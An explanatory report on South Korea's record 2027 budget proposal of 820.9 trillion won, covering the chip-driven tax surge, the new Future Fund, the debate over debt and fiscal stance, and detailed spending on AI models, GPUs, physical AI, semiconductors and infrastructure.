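# The fiscal debate over South Korea's 2027 budget and its spending on AI and chips

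## The budget proposal and how the National Assembly decides on it

On 2 November 2026 President Lee Jae Myung asked the National Assembly, South Korea's single-chamber parliament, to approve a 2027 budget of 820.9 trillion won (about $600 billion), the largest in the country's history and 12.8% more than the 2026 budget. Taxes on the chip industry, whose profits have soared on worldwide demand for artificial intelligence (AI), would more than cover the increase. Lee proposed to spend some of the money on AI and semiconductors and to place a much larger sum in a new public fund, the Future Fund. Politicians and economists argued for three months over how much a government should spend in a boom, whether it should pay off debt first, and how tightly parliament should control the money. The Assembly passed an amended budget on 2 December, after the two main parties reached a deal.

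### The speech of 2 November

Lee began with the economic recovery. Yi (2026), in *Lee pitches future-oriented fund as he seeks parliamentary support for record-high budget*, reports that he cited growth of 3.8% in the first half of 2026, annual exports close to $1 trillion, and national income per head on course to pass $40,000. He also cited forecasts that potential growth, the pace an economy can sustain without overheating, would rise for a second year running, which has not happened in more than four decades. He then turned to those who had not benefited from the recovery, saying that young Koreans still struggle to find a first job, small businesses are in trouble, and the regions lag behind Seoul.

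The budget was his response to both conditions. He promised 21.3 trillion won for AI and the "three megaprojects", which are government programmes for semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI (AI that runs robots and machines). He also promised higher welfare benefits. He said the Future Fund would pay for investment now and steady public finances when tax revenue falls. He asked the Assembly to pass the budget and its accompanying bills by 2 December.

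*李대통령 시정연설…與 30차례 박수·국힘 규탄팻말 붙이고 침묵* (김, 조 and colleagues, Yonhap news agency, 2026) reports that lawmakers of the People Power Party (PPP), the main opposition, met Lee in the entrance hall with chants against a budget that they said ignored the national debt. In the chamber they fixed placards to their laptops, some of which added a "162 trillion" debt-heap fund to 1,400 trillion won of existing debt. Lee's own Democratic Party (DP) applauded thirty times during his speech, which lasted about 27 minutes. A few PPP members walked out midway, and all but one of the rest left as soon as he had finished. The PPP also accuses the government of bullying the judiciary, and one of its lawmakers shouted at Lee to resume the trial, referring to criminal proceedings against him that courts suspended after his election.

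One interruption did concern the budget. Departing from his script, Lee said that the government would issue bonds but would use most of them to repay old ones, so the net increase would be close to zero. PPP lawmakers groaned, and Lee stopped to invite them to speak. His remark is hard to reconcile with his own government's figures. *미래대응기금 104조, 2028 총선용 여유자금이냐* (김, 2026) reports that the PPP's floor leader, Jeong Jeom-sig, went through the government's fiscal plan that afternoon. In the plan, debt rises by 107 trillion won, from 1,412.8 trillion in 2026, after the year's supplementary budget, to 1,519.8 trillion in 2027.

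Lee was more conciliatory about the PPP's main alternative, using the extra revenue to pay down debt. *李대통령, 시정연설서 '성장' 36번…"경쟁이 전쟁 되면 안 돼"* (송 and 최, 2026) quotes him as granting the idea some validity but questioning whether it would serve lasting growth.

Within hours, the DP's chief spokesperson, Park Sung-joon, called the draft a budget for seizing the future early. The PPP's, Park Sung-hoon, called the speech a declaration of the future's destruction and the Fund a giant purse of taxpayers' money. *여야, 李대통령 시정연설에 "미래 선점안" vs "미래 파괴선언"* (서, 김 and 이, 2026) also reports cooler views from two smaller parties to the left of the DP. The Rebuilding Korea Party shared Lee's worry about inequality but wanted closer scrutiny because windfall taxes were funding such large spending. Han Chang-min, floor leader of the Social Democratic Party, thought the draft did too little to spread the gains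 of the AI and chip boom.

### What the government proposed to spend

The headline figure of 820.9 trillion won is total expenditure, which means all the spending the central government plans for 2027. The government expects revenue of 880.8 trillion won. Xinhua's *S. Korea proposes record budget plan for 2027 to drive growth* (2026) gives the amounts for the main fields, and the shares in the last column are calculated from them.

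| Field | 2027 draft (trillion won) | Growth on 2026 | Share of total expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, welfare and employment | 289.0 | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Education | 110.7 | 10.8% | 13.5% |
| Defence | 73.3 | 8.2% | 8.9% |
| Industry, small firms and energy | 41.2 | 29.7% | 5.0% |
| Research and development | 39.5 | 11.2% | 4.8% |
| Environment | 14.6 | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| Culture, sports and tourism | 11.6 | 20.4% | 1.4% |

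The list leaves out general and local administration, another large field, which grows by 22.8% according to 김 (2026), in *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*. This field includes the local share tax, the fixed share of domestic taxes that the central government passes to local governments.

Industry spending grows fastest, but from a small base, and gains about 9 trillion won. Welfare spending grows more slowly than the budget as a whole but gains some 25 trillion won, more than a quarter of the entire increase. The 21.3 trillion won for AI and the megaprojects, which Lee put near the centre of his speech, is 2.6% of total expenditure, and AI matters far more to this budget as a source of revenue.

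### Why tax revenue jumped

Companies around the world are building data centres for AI, which need large quantities of advanced memory chips. Two South Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, are among the leading makers of these chips. According to CNA's *South Korea's president vows to make bold AI investment* (2026), this demand has lifted both the country's exports and the two companies' earnings. Companies pay corporate tax on their profits, so the government collects more revenue as those profits grow.

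Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix could pay more than half of South Korea's corporate tax in 2027. The Ministry of Finance and Economy expects 216.7 trillion won from corporate tax that year and 180 trillion won from income tax, according to *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (Park, 2026). Corporate tax would supply 37% of all national taxes. *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix are keeping Korea afloat* (Financial News, 2026) reports an April 2026 estimate by an analyst at KB Securities, a brokerage. If Samsung earned an operating profit of 300 trillion won and SK Hynix 200 trillion, the two would pay about 125 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027, or about 58% of the ministry's later forecast. The comparison is rough, since the analyst assumed the profits and made the estimate months before the ministry's forecast.

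Revenue from other taxes has risen too. In a radio interview summarised in Financial News' *Cheong Wa Dae* (2026), Ryu Deok-hyeon, the president's senior secretary for fiscal planning, put the chip industry first but also named income tax, the tax on share trading and taxes on consumption. In March the finance minister, Koo Yun Cheol, told parliament that a surging stock market had more than doubled revenue from the tax on stock transactions, according to Bloomberg's *S.Korea Sees Strong Tax Revenue, Eyes Extra Budget Without Bonds* (2026). Song Eon-seog, a PPP member of the Assembly's budget committee, calculated that corporate tax accounts for 68% of the expected increase in taxes. Song complained in 뉴스토마토's *송언석 "821조 예산안, 감당불가·용납불가…이재명정권 '돈 잔치'* (2026) that the government had in effect bet the country's finances on chips. If the 68% is right, about 132 trillion won of the increase comes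 from taxes on company profits and about 62 trillion from other taxes.

The government puts that increase at 194.2 trillion won, measured from the 2026 budget as the Assembly first passed it. This would take national taxes to 584.4 trillion. *반도체붐에 세수 '역대 최대'…미래기금에 56조 더 넣을 수 있어* (이, 2026) reports that in late September the government raised its estimate of 2026 taxes to a record 478.6 trillion won. On that estimate, taxes would rise by about 106 trillion in 2027, because nearly half of the 194.2 trillion increase had already happened in 2026.

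Forecasts for 2027 changed just as fast. The government's original forecast was 412 trillion won. In July, Park Hong-keun, the minister of planning and budget, expected more than 500 trillion, according to Financial News' *Park Hong-keun* (2026). Seven weeks later, the forecast in the draft budget was 584.4 trillion. The total increase of 172 trillion won is larger than the Future Fund. Because it depended on the fortunes of one industry, the forecast could presumably fall just as quickly.

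### Accounts, funds, deficit and debt

Much of the quarrel turns on which total a speaker picks, so the main ones need a definition.

Total expenditure includes central government spending from both budget accounts and public funds. The budget accounts consist of a general account, which uses tax revenue to pay for most ordinary government spending, and special accounts, which reserve certain revenue for a specific purpose. The 2027 draft creates a special account of 2.6 trillion won for the semiconductor industry. A public fund, such as the National Pension Fund, has its own income and spending plan and can carry money over from year to year. The Assembly votes on the funds' plans as well as the budget accounts, but the government may later change a fund's main spending items by up to a set percentage, called the discretion limit, without another vote. The limit for the Future Fund became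 a separate point of dispute.

Growth rates are normally calculated from the previous year's original budget, which is the one the Assembly passed before any supplementary budget. The 820.9 trillion won proposed for 2027 is 93 trillion won, or 12.8%, more than the original 2026 budget of 727.9 trillion won. The increase is smaller when measured against the government's final spending plan for 2026, which includes a supplementary budget.

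Revenue in the draft exceeds spending by 59.9 trillion won, but this surplus belongs to the social security funds. The National Pension in particular collects more in contributions than it pays out, because most of its members have yet to retire, and the government cannot treat their money as its own. South Korea's main measure of the deficit, the managed fiscal balance, therefore excludes the surpluses of the social security funds. By this measure the draft has a deficit of 0.1% of gross domestic product (GDP), or roughly 3 trillion won, which implies a surplus of some 63 trillion won in the social security funds. The 2026 budget had a managed deficit of 3.9% of GDP.

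National debt is the gross debt of central and local government, before subtracting any government savings. A government that borrows 100 won and keeps it in the bank raises its national debt by 100 won, although it is no poorer. Something similar happens in the draft budget, where the managed deficit almost disappears but national debt grows by 107 trillion won in a year when the government plans to put 104.4 trillion won into the Future Fund's reserve.

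Although the debt itself rises, the debt ratio, which is national debt as a percentage of GDP, falls from 51.6% in the 2026 budget to 48.3%, because the government expects GDP to grow faster than debt. Lee can therefore correctly point to a falling ratio and the PPP to a rising total. Financial News' *Lee administration to set record 821 trillion won budget next year* (2026) quotes Park Hong-keun promising that the budget would drive growth and improve fiscal soundness at once. The falling ratio fits that promise better than the rising total does.

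### From draft to vote

Park's Ministry of Planning and Budget drafts the budget, while the Ministry of Finance and Economy forecasts tax revenue. The cabinet approved the 2027 draft on 1 September and planned to submit it to the Assembly on 3 September, the legal deadline. The government must submit its budget at least 120 days before the fiscal year starts on 1 January.

The Assembly starts serious work on the budget only in the autumn. *821조 예산전쟁 개막…與野, '미래대응기금' 격돌 전망*, a report by 라 (2026) for the news site iNews24, gives the order of events. The Special Committee on Budget and Accounts (the budget committee) heard outside experts on 30 October and, after the president's speech, questioned ministers on the whole budget on 4 and 5 November. The standing committees, each of which oversees particular ministries, examine the parts of the budget that concern them and send their findings to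 the budget committee, which reviews everything together. It set aside 9 to 12 November to go through the ministries, and a subcommittee began settling cuts and increases item by item on 16 November, according to the timetable in 라 (2026), *與 "821조 예산 사수…'민생경제 회복' 초점"*. The full Assembly, or plenary, has the final vote. Lawmakers can draw on the non-partisan fiscal analysts of the National Assembly Budget Office (NABO), whose forecasts both parties quote selectively.

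Article 54 of the Constitution requires the Assembly to decide on the budget at least thirty days before the fiscal year begins, which makes 2 December the deadline. The Assembly has often missed this deadline, which carries no penalty. If there is still no budget on 1 January, the government may keep its offices running, meet its legal obligations and continue existing projects, in line with the previous year's budget. It cannot start anything new, so a Future Fund would have had to wait until the budget passed.

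The National Assembly Act makes it hard to stall the budget in committee. If the committees have not finished by 30 November, the government's budget goes to the plenary automatically the next day, together with the revenue bills the Speaker has attached to it, unless the Speaker and the parties' floor leaders agree to wait. The version that reaches the floor is the government's own, without any of the changes discussed in committee, so an opposition party that drags out the talks may end up with less than it could have had by settling.

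Under Article 57 of the Constitution, the Assembly may cut any item in the budget, but it needs the government's consent to increase an item or add a new one. Lawmakers nearly always want additions, at least for their districts, so they need the government's cooperation even when they have the votes. The DP ran into this limit in December 2024, when it was in opposition but held a majority. After talks with the government of Yoon Suk Yeol, Lee's predecessor, failed, the DP passed a 2025 budget that cut 4.1 trillion won from the government's proposal and added nothing.

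In 2026 the DP held both the presidency and a majority in the National Assembly. At the last general election, in April 2024, the DP and its satellite party won 175 of the 300 seats, and the PPP and its satellite won 108. Resignations and by-elections have changed individual seats since then. A budget passes if more than half of all members attend and a majority of those present vote for it, so the DP could pass one alone and the PPP could not block it. The Speaker, Cho Jeong-sik, also came from the DP, and DP members chaired the standing committees for finance and for public administration. The PPP could still make a one-sided vote embarrassing and offer its consent in exchange for changes.

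The PPP opened by demanding that the government cut at least 30 trillion won from the draft and spend the Future Fund's 104.4 trillion won reserve on reducing the national debt. Jeong Jeom-sig said on the day of the speech that the party could not agree to such an irresponsible budget. Kim Min-seok, the DP's leader, promised to protect the money for young people, small businesses and farmers, and his party promised to pass the budget on time. Two days later, the prime minister, Han Seong-sook, defended the draft before the budget committee. 조 (2026), in *'821조 예산 심사' 첫날⋯與 '미래선점' 野 '구제불능' 충돌*, reports that the DP objected to a party naming its cut before it had properly examined the budget. Thirty trillion won was about a third of the planned increase in spending, and more than the government proposed to spend on AI and all three megaprojects together.

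## What the AI and chip money buys

The 21.3 trillion won (about $15.6 billion) for AI and the three megaprojects pays for many programmes in several ministries. The most expensive, at 4.7 trillion won, is an attempt to build a Korean AI model that can compete with the world's best. Others include a free chatbot for the public, robot trials in factories and on farms, support for chip production, and new electricity substations. Officials also quote other totals for AI and technology, but these overlap, so adding them up counts some of the money twice.

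### The parts of the 21.3 trillion won

The government and the DP agreed on five spending priorities on 25 August, with "the three megaprojects and AI" first, according to 정 (2026), *당정, 내년 800조원대 슈퍼예산…“3대 메가·AI 집중 투자*. Spending on this priority nearly doubles in the 2027 budget, from 10.8 trillion won in 2026. Jun (2026), *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*, assigns all of this spending to the megaprojects, but more than half appears to go to AI programmes outside them.

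Most of the breakdown comes from 박 (2026), *821조 슈퍼예산 편성...AI·반도체·청년 미래대응 집중*. The figure for AI models and services comes from the headline of Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026). The article also gives 340 billion won for semiconductors and 200 billion won for infrastructure. Those two figures must be translation errors, because the new semiconductor account alone is worth 2.6 trillion won. If the true amounts are about ten times larger, the parts add up to 21.1 trillion won, and rounding can explain the remaining difference from the total.

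| Part | 2027 draft (trillion won) | Largest known item |
|---|---|---|
| AI models and services | about 12 | Korean frontier model, 4.7 |
| Semiconductors | about 3.4 | Special account, 2.6 |
| Physical AI | 3.1 | Field trials, 2.6 |
| Power, water and industrial sites | 2.1 | Stabilising the power grid, 0.6 |
| AI data centres | 0.5 | Research on equipment and cloud technology, 0.15 |

On these figures, the three megaprojects receive about 7 trillion won, a third of the total, or 9 trillion including the infrastructure that serves them.

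### Other totals and how they overlap

The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) runs most of the AI programmes. Its AI budget would rise by about 85%, from 5.1 to 9.4 trillion won. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reports that the 9.4 trillion won is 57% of all government spending on AI, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding*, reports that this total would grow by 67%, which implies that it was about 9.9 trillion won in 2026.

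The government's total AI spending, 16.5 trillion won, is smaller than the 21.3 trillion won for "AI and the three megaprojects" mainly because the larger figure includes chip production, power lines and water pipes. AI models and services, physical AI and data centres come to about 15.6 trillion won in the table above, close to the 16.5 trillion, so the two totals probably count mostly the same programmes. The match is not exact, since 박 lists 2.1 trillion won of AI training for 3.9 million people among the "growth engines", the second of the government's five priorities.

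The growth engines have a budget of 62.8 trillion won, which includes the whole research and development (R&D) budget of 39.5 trillion. The government presents this as separate from the 21.3 trillion for the megaprojects, but mt.co.kr's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026) reports that 5.8 trillion won of the R&D budget belongs to the megaprojects. Adding the budgets for these first two priorities to get 84.1 trillion won for technology would therefore count up to 5.8 trillion twice.

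| Total | 2027 draft (trillion won) | Growth on 2026 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and the three megaprojects | 21.3 | 97.2% | Includes 5.8 of R&D |
| All government AI spending | about 16.5 | 67% | Probably mostly within the 21.3 |
| Science ministry's AI budget | 9.4 | 85% | 57% of all government AI spending |
| Growth engines | 62.8 | 22.7% | Includes the R&D budget |
| R&D | 39.5 | 11.2% | Cuts across most of the other totals |

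The 13.8 trillion won for ten strategic technologies is also research money. AI receives 4.1 trillion won of it, the largest share. The rest goes to fields such as robots, semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology, so the total is a poor measure of AI spending.

The Future Fund would spend 45.4 trillion won on projects in 2027, and 김 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] AI·청년·지방·인재에 45.4조…'미래대응기금' 주요 사업은*, lists AI and advanced industry among them. The Fund is a source of money, while the headings above describe purposes, so an AI programme in the Fund's plan can also be part of the 21.3 trillion won.

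### Ten thousand GPUs

The science ministry wants 3.85 trillion won, or 41% of its AI budget, to obtain 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation when a company trains or runs an AI model. The GPUs would be of the class of Vera Rubin, the latest generation from the American company Nvidia.

The budget line works out at 385 million won per GPU, or about $280,000, but *과기정통부 역대 최대 규모 2027년 예산안 발표* (김, 2026) describes it as funding for AI computing resources, of which the 10,000 GPUs are one part. The two earlier rounds of GPU buying also paid for installation. In 2026 three cloud computing companies, Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group, won contracts to buy GPUs, install them in data centres and offer them as a service. The amounts for 2025 and 2026 below come from *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026).

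| Year | Budget (trillion won) | GPUs | Cost per GPU (million won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.5 | 13,000 | 115 |
| 2026 | 2.08 | 9,704 | 214 |
| 2027 draft | 3.85 | 10,000 | 385 |

The cost per GPU has more than tripled in two years, partly because the government is buying newer models. The 2026 purchase consisted of 2,016 Vera Rubin GPUs and 7,688 of the older B300. The ministry also blamed higher memory and storage prices, which result from the same chip boom that is funding the purchases.

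The 2026 budget proposal aimed for 15,000 more GPUs, according to 장 (2026), in *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다*, but costs rose and almost the whole allocation went on 9,704. The 2027 draft assumes a much higher unit cost, which should make a shortfall of that size less likely. The developers would not have to wait for the new hardware, because the ministry plans to start with 7,000 GPUs it already has and 8,000 rented ones.

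Spending on training data would rise from 30 billion to 800 billion won. The ministry wants high-quality data totaling about one trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Another 25 billion won would go to training specialists. These items and computing add up to 4.675 trillion won, with computing accounting for 82%. This is why politicians and newspapers describe the same project as costing 4.6, 4.7 or 5 trillion won.

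The ministry also plans to double its funding for AI safety technology to 15.2 billion won, which is 0.4% of what it would spend on computing. It would spend more on security, with 70 billion won for a new service to help small firms deal with AI-related threats and 55 billion won for research on automated defence against cyberattacks.

### Who should build the model

In late June, Lee said the country would need a large number of GPUs, perhaps funded by another supplementary budget. Financial News' *Is the national budget a personal piggy bank?* (2026) reports that the PPP accused him of using AI as one more excuse for extra spending. A few days later, news emerged of a plan to spend 5 trillion won of tax revenue from the chip boom on 10,000 GPUs and a Korean AI model. 이데일리's *과기부 “5조원·GPU 1만개는 너무 앞선 얘기…프론티어 AI 위해 선택과 집중 필요* (2026) reports that the science ministry called the figures premature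 and said it had decided nothing. The draft budget included almost exactly those figures two months later.

South Korea already runs a contest to produce a home-grown foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that companies can adapt to many tasks. The ministry supplies each contestant with about 1,000 GPUs, eliminates some contestants at each evaluation and concentrates its support on the rest. The third evaluation is due in early 2027. Critics say the contest takes too long and spreads GPUs over too many firms in its early stages, so none of them can keep pace with the leading foreign developers.

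The new project takes the opposite approach. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, explained the change to the Assembly's science committee on 23 October, during parliament's annual audit of the ministries. According to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, the ministry first considered giving the project to the contest's two winners. Each would have gone from about 1,000 GPUs to 10,000 or more, and Bae expected accusations of favouritism. The ministry therefore decided to invite separate bids. It also decided to take a stake in the developer instead of paying a grant.

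Unlike a grant, a stake would give taxpayers a share of any profit. A stake does less to answer the charge of favouritism, because the government would still choose one developer and then have a financial interest in its success. Park Jeong-ha, a PPP member of the committee, pointed out that the plan combined 5 trillion won of public money with 11 trillion from private investors. Park feared that a company with 16 trillion won in capital would have a monopoly, and that firms would feel pressure to invest in it. Bae replied that the government had not yet decided whether to set up a special company.

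Critics of the contest want the government to concentrate its resources, but Park worries about the consequences of doing so, and it is hard to satisfy both. Concentrating resources makes sense if the aim is a frontier model, because ten companies with 1,000 GPUs each are unlikely to produce one. But the choice of company then matters a great deal, and the government asked for the money before it had decided how to choose. 유 (2026), in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, complained in mid-October that the ministry had published neither selection criteria nor the form its support would take, so companies could not tell what they stood to gain.

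Park also struggled to find out where the project had come from. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*, reports that Bae told the audit hearing on 6 October that he had proposed the project and discussed it with the presidential office and the fiscal authorities. He said it was still at the "ideation" stage and that some meetings had no written minutes. At the later hearing, Bae said the ministry had handed over every formal record. Lawmakers could read its first budget request but not keep a copy, because the fiscal authorities objected to releasing it.

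### A free chatbot, robots and chips

"AI for everyone", a new programme with a budget of 250 billion won, would offer every resident a free chatbot and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for the user), all running on Korean models. In August the government chose three consortia, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, to provide it. A ministry official, Gong Jin-ho, said that the budget would pay to rent about 2,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs and could serve some 10 million users a day. That is 25,000 won a year for each daily user, and one GPU for every 5,000 users. The programme is cheap if this estimate of capacity holds, but 10 million people may not want to use it when they can already choose from several foreign chatbots.

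Spending on physical AI would more than triple, from 0.9 to 3.1 trillion won. Jun reports that 2.6 trillion won of the total is for demonstration projects. The government has chosen eight areas for these, including farming, construction, defence, care work and ports. It also plans to buy Korean AI robots in large numbers for public services. A 290 billion won programme would turn the know-how of experienced factory workers into data for AI systems. The postal service would test Korean robots in sorting and delivery, at a cost of 26 billion won.

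South Korea can try such machines in its large manufacturing sector. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the government to turn the country's production know-how in chips, cars, ships and batteries into an advantage in AI. Ko suggests that universities and manufacturers test physical AI on real production lines and work together to solve assembly and inspection problems.

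The semiconductor special account, which is separate from the robot trials, is also worth 2.6 trillion won. It is meant to expand production capacity, develop core technologies and support the industry's suppliers. The draft also provides 1.5 trillion won in 2027 for a new chip cluster in the southwest, as part of a four-year plan to spend 6 trillion won. Some of this money may come from the special account.

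These sums are small compared with the industry's own plans. AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment* (2026) puts the private investment planned for the southwest, led by Samsung and SK Hynix, at 800 trillion won. The government's 6 trillion is less than 1% of that. It can hardly determine whether the companies build, but it might affect how soon they can start production, because a chip factory needs a great deal of electricity and clean water. Lawmakers questioned the cluster's funding in committee on 10 November, according to *호남 반도체 클러스터·미래대응기금 운용 ‘도마’* (이, 2026).

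Infrastructure accounts for 2.1 trillion won. Financial News itemises much of it:

- 611 billion won to stabilise the electricity grid, partly with large batteries
- 500 billion in new capital for the state power company, KEPCO, to invest in the grid
- 250 billion in new capital for the state water company, K-water
- 128 billion for water supply to industrial sites in the southwest and in the central Chungcheong region
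- 88 billion for underground cables and substations at new chip sites

A smaller group of programmes is meant to create Korean suppliers for the AI boom. The government would spend 67 billion won on a laboratory where manufacturers can test servers, power supplies and cooling systems for AI data centres under realistic conditions. It would also spend 90 billion won to show that Korean AI chips work with Korean models and services. According to *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.6조…AI 9.4조원 '84.3% 증액'* (박, 2026), the ministry aims to bring Korean AI chips to market and secure reference installations for them.

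### AI's share of the budget

AI is listed first among the budget's five priorities but gets the least money, 21.3 trillion won, or 2.6% of total expenditure. Reducing inequality and developing the regions gets the most, at 117.1 trillion won. Young people get 43.3 trillion, and safety and security, listed last, gets 38.3 trillion.

AI looks more important when only new spending is counted. No other priority grows nearly as fast in percentage terms, though the 10.5 trillion won added to the AI heading is only about 11% of the increase in total expenditure.

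Some of the spending counted as AI is only loosely connected with it. The science ministry's AI budget includes 106 billion won for "smart villages", a programme to spread digital services in local communities, and 185 billion won for "AI-centred universities", which would increase in number from 18 to 67. Neither is necessarily a waste, but the ministry has good reason to apply the AI label broadly because AI is the government's first priority. The 85% rise in the AI budget therefore partly reflects what officials chose to include in it.

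The R&D budget grows more slowly than total expenditure, so its share falls from 4.9% to 4.8%. mt.co.kr reports a worry that AI will crowd out basic science. The science ministry's grants to individual basic researchers rise by less than 8%, from 2.27 to 2.44 trillion won. Gu Hyuk-chae, the first vice minister, answered that basic research was still growing and that the government was also investing in fusion, nuclear energy and quantum technology.

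### The case for public money

An ageing workforce and weak productivity have brought the economy's potential growth rate down to around 1%, and the government hopes that AI will raise it. At the cabinet meeting of 1 September, Lee described the spending as a way to enlarge the economy and so increase future tax revenue. On this view, the extra revenue would help to pay for the spending.

Two further arguments for the Korean frontier model concern cost and security. 장 explains that its supporters believe no Korean company can afford the necessary computing power alone. The science ministry also does not want the country to depend entirely on foreign models. 강 (2026), in *과기부 내년 예산 29.6조원 역대 최대…AI 예산 9.4조로 84% 급증*, reports that the ministry has long presented a top-class model as a matter of national security as well as competitiveness.

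These arguments support some items better than others. The case for power lines and water supply is the easiest to make, because many firms can share them and they will remain useful even if AI demand disappoints. The frontier model is a much riskier investment. GPUs lose value quickly as better ones appear, and the leading developers will keep improving their models while South Korea catches up. The security argument may justify a model somewhat behind the best, as long as it is good enough for government use. The growth argument holds only if businesses choose the Korean model over its rivals, or at least learn something valuable from building it.

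Much of the spending will also leave the country. 장 recalls that when GPUs took more than 2 trillion won of the ministry's AI budget in 2026, critics complained that the benefits went to foreign chipmakers and the few Korean firms large enough to win the contracts. The GPU budget for 2027 is nearly twice as large. The complaint has some merit, but a government that wants to train a frontier model quickly has few alternatives to Nvidia.

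### Finding customers for Korean AI

Nearly all of the 4.7 trillion won for the frontier model goes to producing it, and very little to finding buyers. People in the industry see this as a serious gap. 김 (2026) published the views of several of them in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* on 3 December, the day after the budget passed with the science ministry's AI total intact.

Ko, the Keimyung University computer scientist, wants the government to become the first customer of Korean AI companies. Start-ups with good technology often fail to win contracts because they have no track record. Sales to public bodies would give them one to show private clients. Ko also wants officials to build as few public chatbots of their own as possible, since free government services could take business from the companies the budget is supposed to help.

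"AI for everyone" partly answers Ko's request, because the government pays private companies to provide the service. But these companies are among the largest technology companies in the country and need little help finding customers. The robot purchases are closer to what Ko wants, though a company could survive on government contracts for years without making anything that a private customer would choose. Kim Dong-hwan, who heads the AI company 42Maru, also wants the government to create early demand, but would judge the budget by how many firms grow through AI and how much economic value they produce, which would be a better test than the amount spent.

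Smaller firms also worry about access. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the AI company ThinkforBL, accepts that no budget can reach everyone but says the government should correct gaps caused by lopsided allocation. Ko proposes reserving some GPUs for small companies and university laboratories and publishing the allocation rules early. This would make the spending fairer but leave fewer GPUs for training a frontier model, so the ministry would have to decide how much it is willing to slow that training.

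Chae Hyo-keun, vice chair of the Korea IT Service Industry Association, sees little in the budget for the software companies needed to turn AI models into usable products. He thinks most small businesses would gain more from help using existing AI services than from developing their own. Kim Kee-eung, a professor at the science university KAIST, is concerned for research that has no immediate use. Kim thinks catching up with today's leaders matters, but so does supporting the students and young researchers who might develop what comes next.

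### Duplication and slow delivery

NABO, the Assembly's budget office, has criticised three public AI services for overlapping: an AI assistant that the interior ministry runs with Naver and Kakao, a platform for handling citizens' petitions, and "AI for everyone". It also thought the agents in "AI for everyone" closely resembled what a new unit in the science ministry was developing. 서 (2026), in *[단독] "개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*, reports that the PPP is seeking to cut that unit's entire 2027 budget.

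The ministry set up the unit in July to hire AI experts from the private sector as civil servants, so that the government could build services itself instead of contracting them out. It advertised 26 posts. Eleven candidates passed, but four withdrew, leaving seven who were expected to start. The normal salary ceiling for 23 of the posts is below 100 million won, while AI developers with more than twelve years' experience earned about 107 million won on average in early 2025. Some at large companies make 200 million won with bonuses.

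Kim Jang-gyeom, a PPP member of the science committee, called on the Assembly to cut the unit's entire 2027 operating budget of 6.8 billion won. Kim said the government should coordinate the ministries' AI projects and leave development to private firms. On 17 November, the budget subcommittee postponed its decision.

Kim has a good case against this unit, but its budget is less than 0.1% of the ministry's AI spending, so abolishing it would save almost nothing. The hiring failure is more worrying because larger programmes may face the same problem. The government can buy GPUs within months if the supplier has them, but experienced developers are scarce, and spending 25 billion won on training specialists will not produce many in 2027.

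Lawmakers also questioned delivery in other programmes. 오 (2026), in *[2027 예산] 李 정부 핵심사업 국회서 손질...청년주택 줄이고 지역 AI에 힘 싣는다* reports that when they reviewed funding for start-ups and advanced industries, they asked for results and concrete spending plans to match the size of the investment. The frontier project is the most open to this criticism. In 2026 the science ministry did not announce the contractors for its GPU programme until 8 June, although it had run a similar programme the year before. For the frontier model, it has to write the rules, choose a developer, agree on the government's stake, bring in private investors and then obtain the GPUs.

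The decision to buy a stake could also make progress harder to judge. The ministry can transfer capital to a company in a single payment, and the accounts may then show the money as spent before the company has installed any GPUs. At the end of 2027, the number of GPUs in use and the quality of any model trained on them will be better evidence of whether the project is on schedule than the share of the budget the ministry has paid out.

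## Record spending growth during an economic boom

Spending would grow by 93 trillion won in 2027. Most of the increase would go to welfare, education, local government and other ordinary government functions that have little to do with AI. The increase as a whole raises the broader question of whether a government should spend so much more when the economy is already growing fast and the central bank is raising interest rates.

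According to an analysis in the Korea Herald, governments normally restrain spending in good times to limit inflation and save money for later shocks, but South Korea seemed about to do the reverse. Lee and his ministers answered that the country needed investment more than restraint.

### What makes a budget expansionary

Fiscal policy is expansionary if it adds more to demand for goods and services than it did the year before, and contractionary if it adds less. Economists call this the fiscal stance. A government that runs the same large deficit every year therefore has a roughly neutral stance. Economists can't observe the stance directly, and three common ways of estimating it produce different results for the draft 2027 budget.

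| Measure | 2026 budget | 2027 draft | Stance it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of total expenditure | 8.1% | 12.8% | Strongly expansionary |
| Managed deficit, share of GDP | 3.9% | 0.1% | Strongly contractionary |
| Managed deficit without the Future Fund's revenue, share of GDP | about 3.9% | about 5.3% | Moderately expansionary |

Headlines focused on spending growth, the simplest measure. The previous record was 10.6% in 2009, when the government was fighting the global financial crisis. Growth has mostly been far lower since then. 김 gives 5.1% for 2023, 2.8% for 2024, 2.5% for 2025 and 8.1% for 2026. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *South Korea proposes record $761b 2027 budget to supercharge AI investment* (2026), describes the years under Lee's predecessor as austerity, although spending rose in each of them. The 2023 to 2025 budgets raised spending by about 11% in total, less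 than Lee proposed for 2027 alone.

Some press coverage gives the 2026 base as 729.9 trillion won instead of 727.9 trillion, which would make the growth 12.5%. The higher figure is probably a misprint, because it does not match the reported increase of 93 trillion won.

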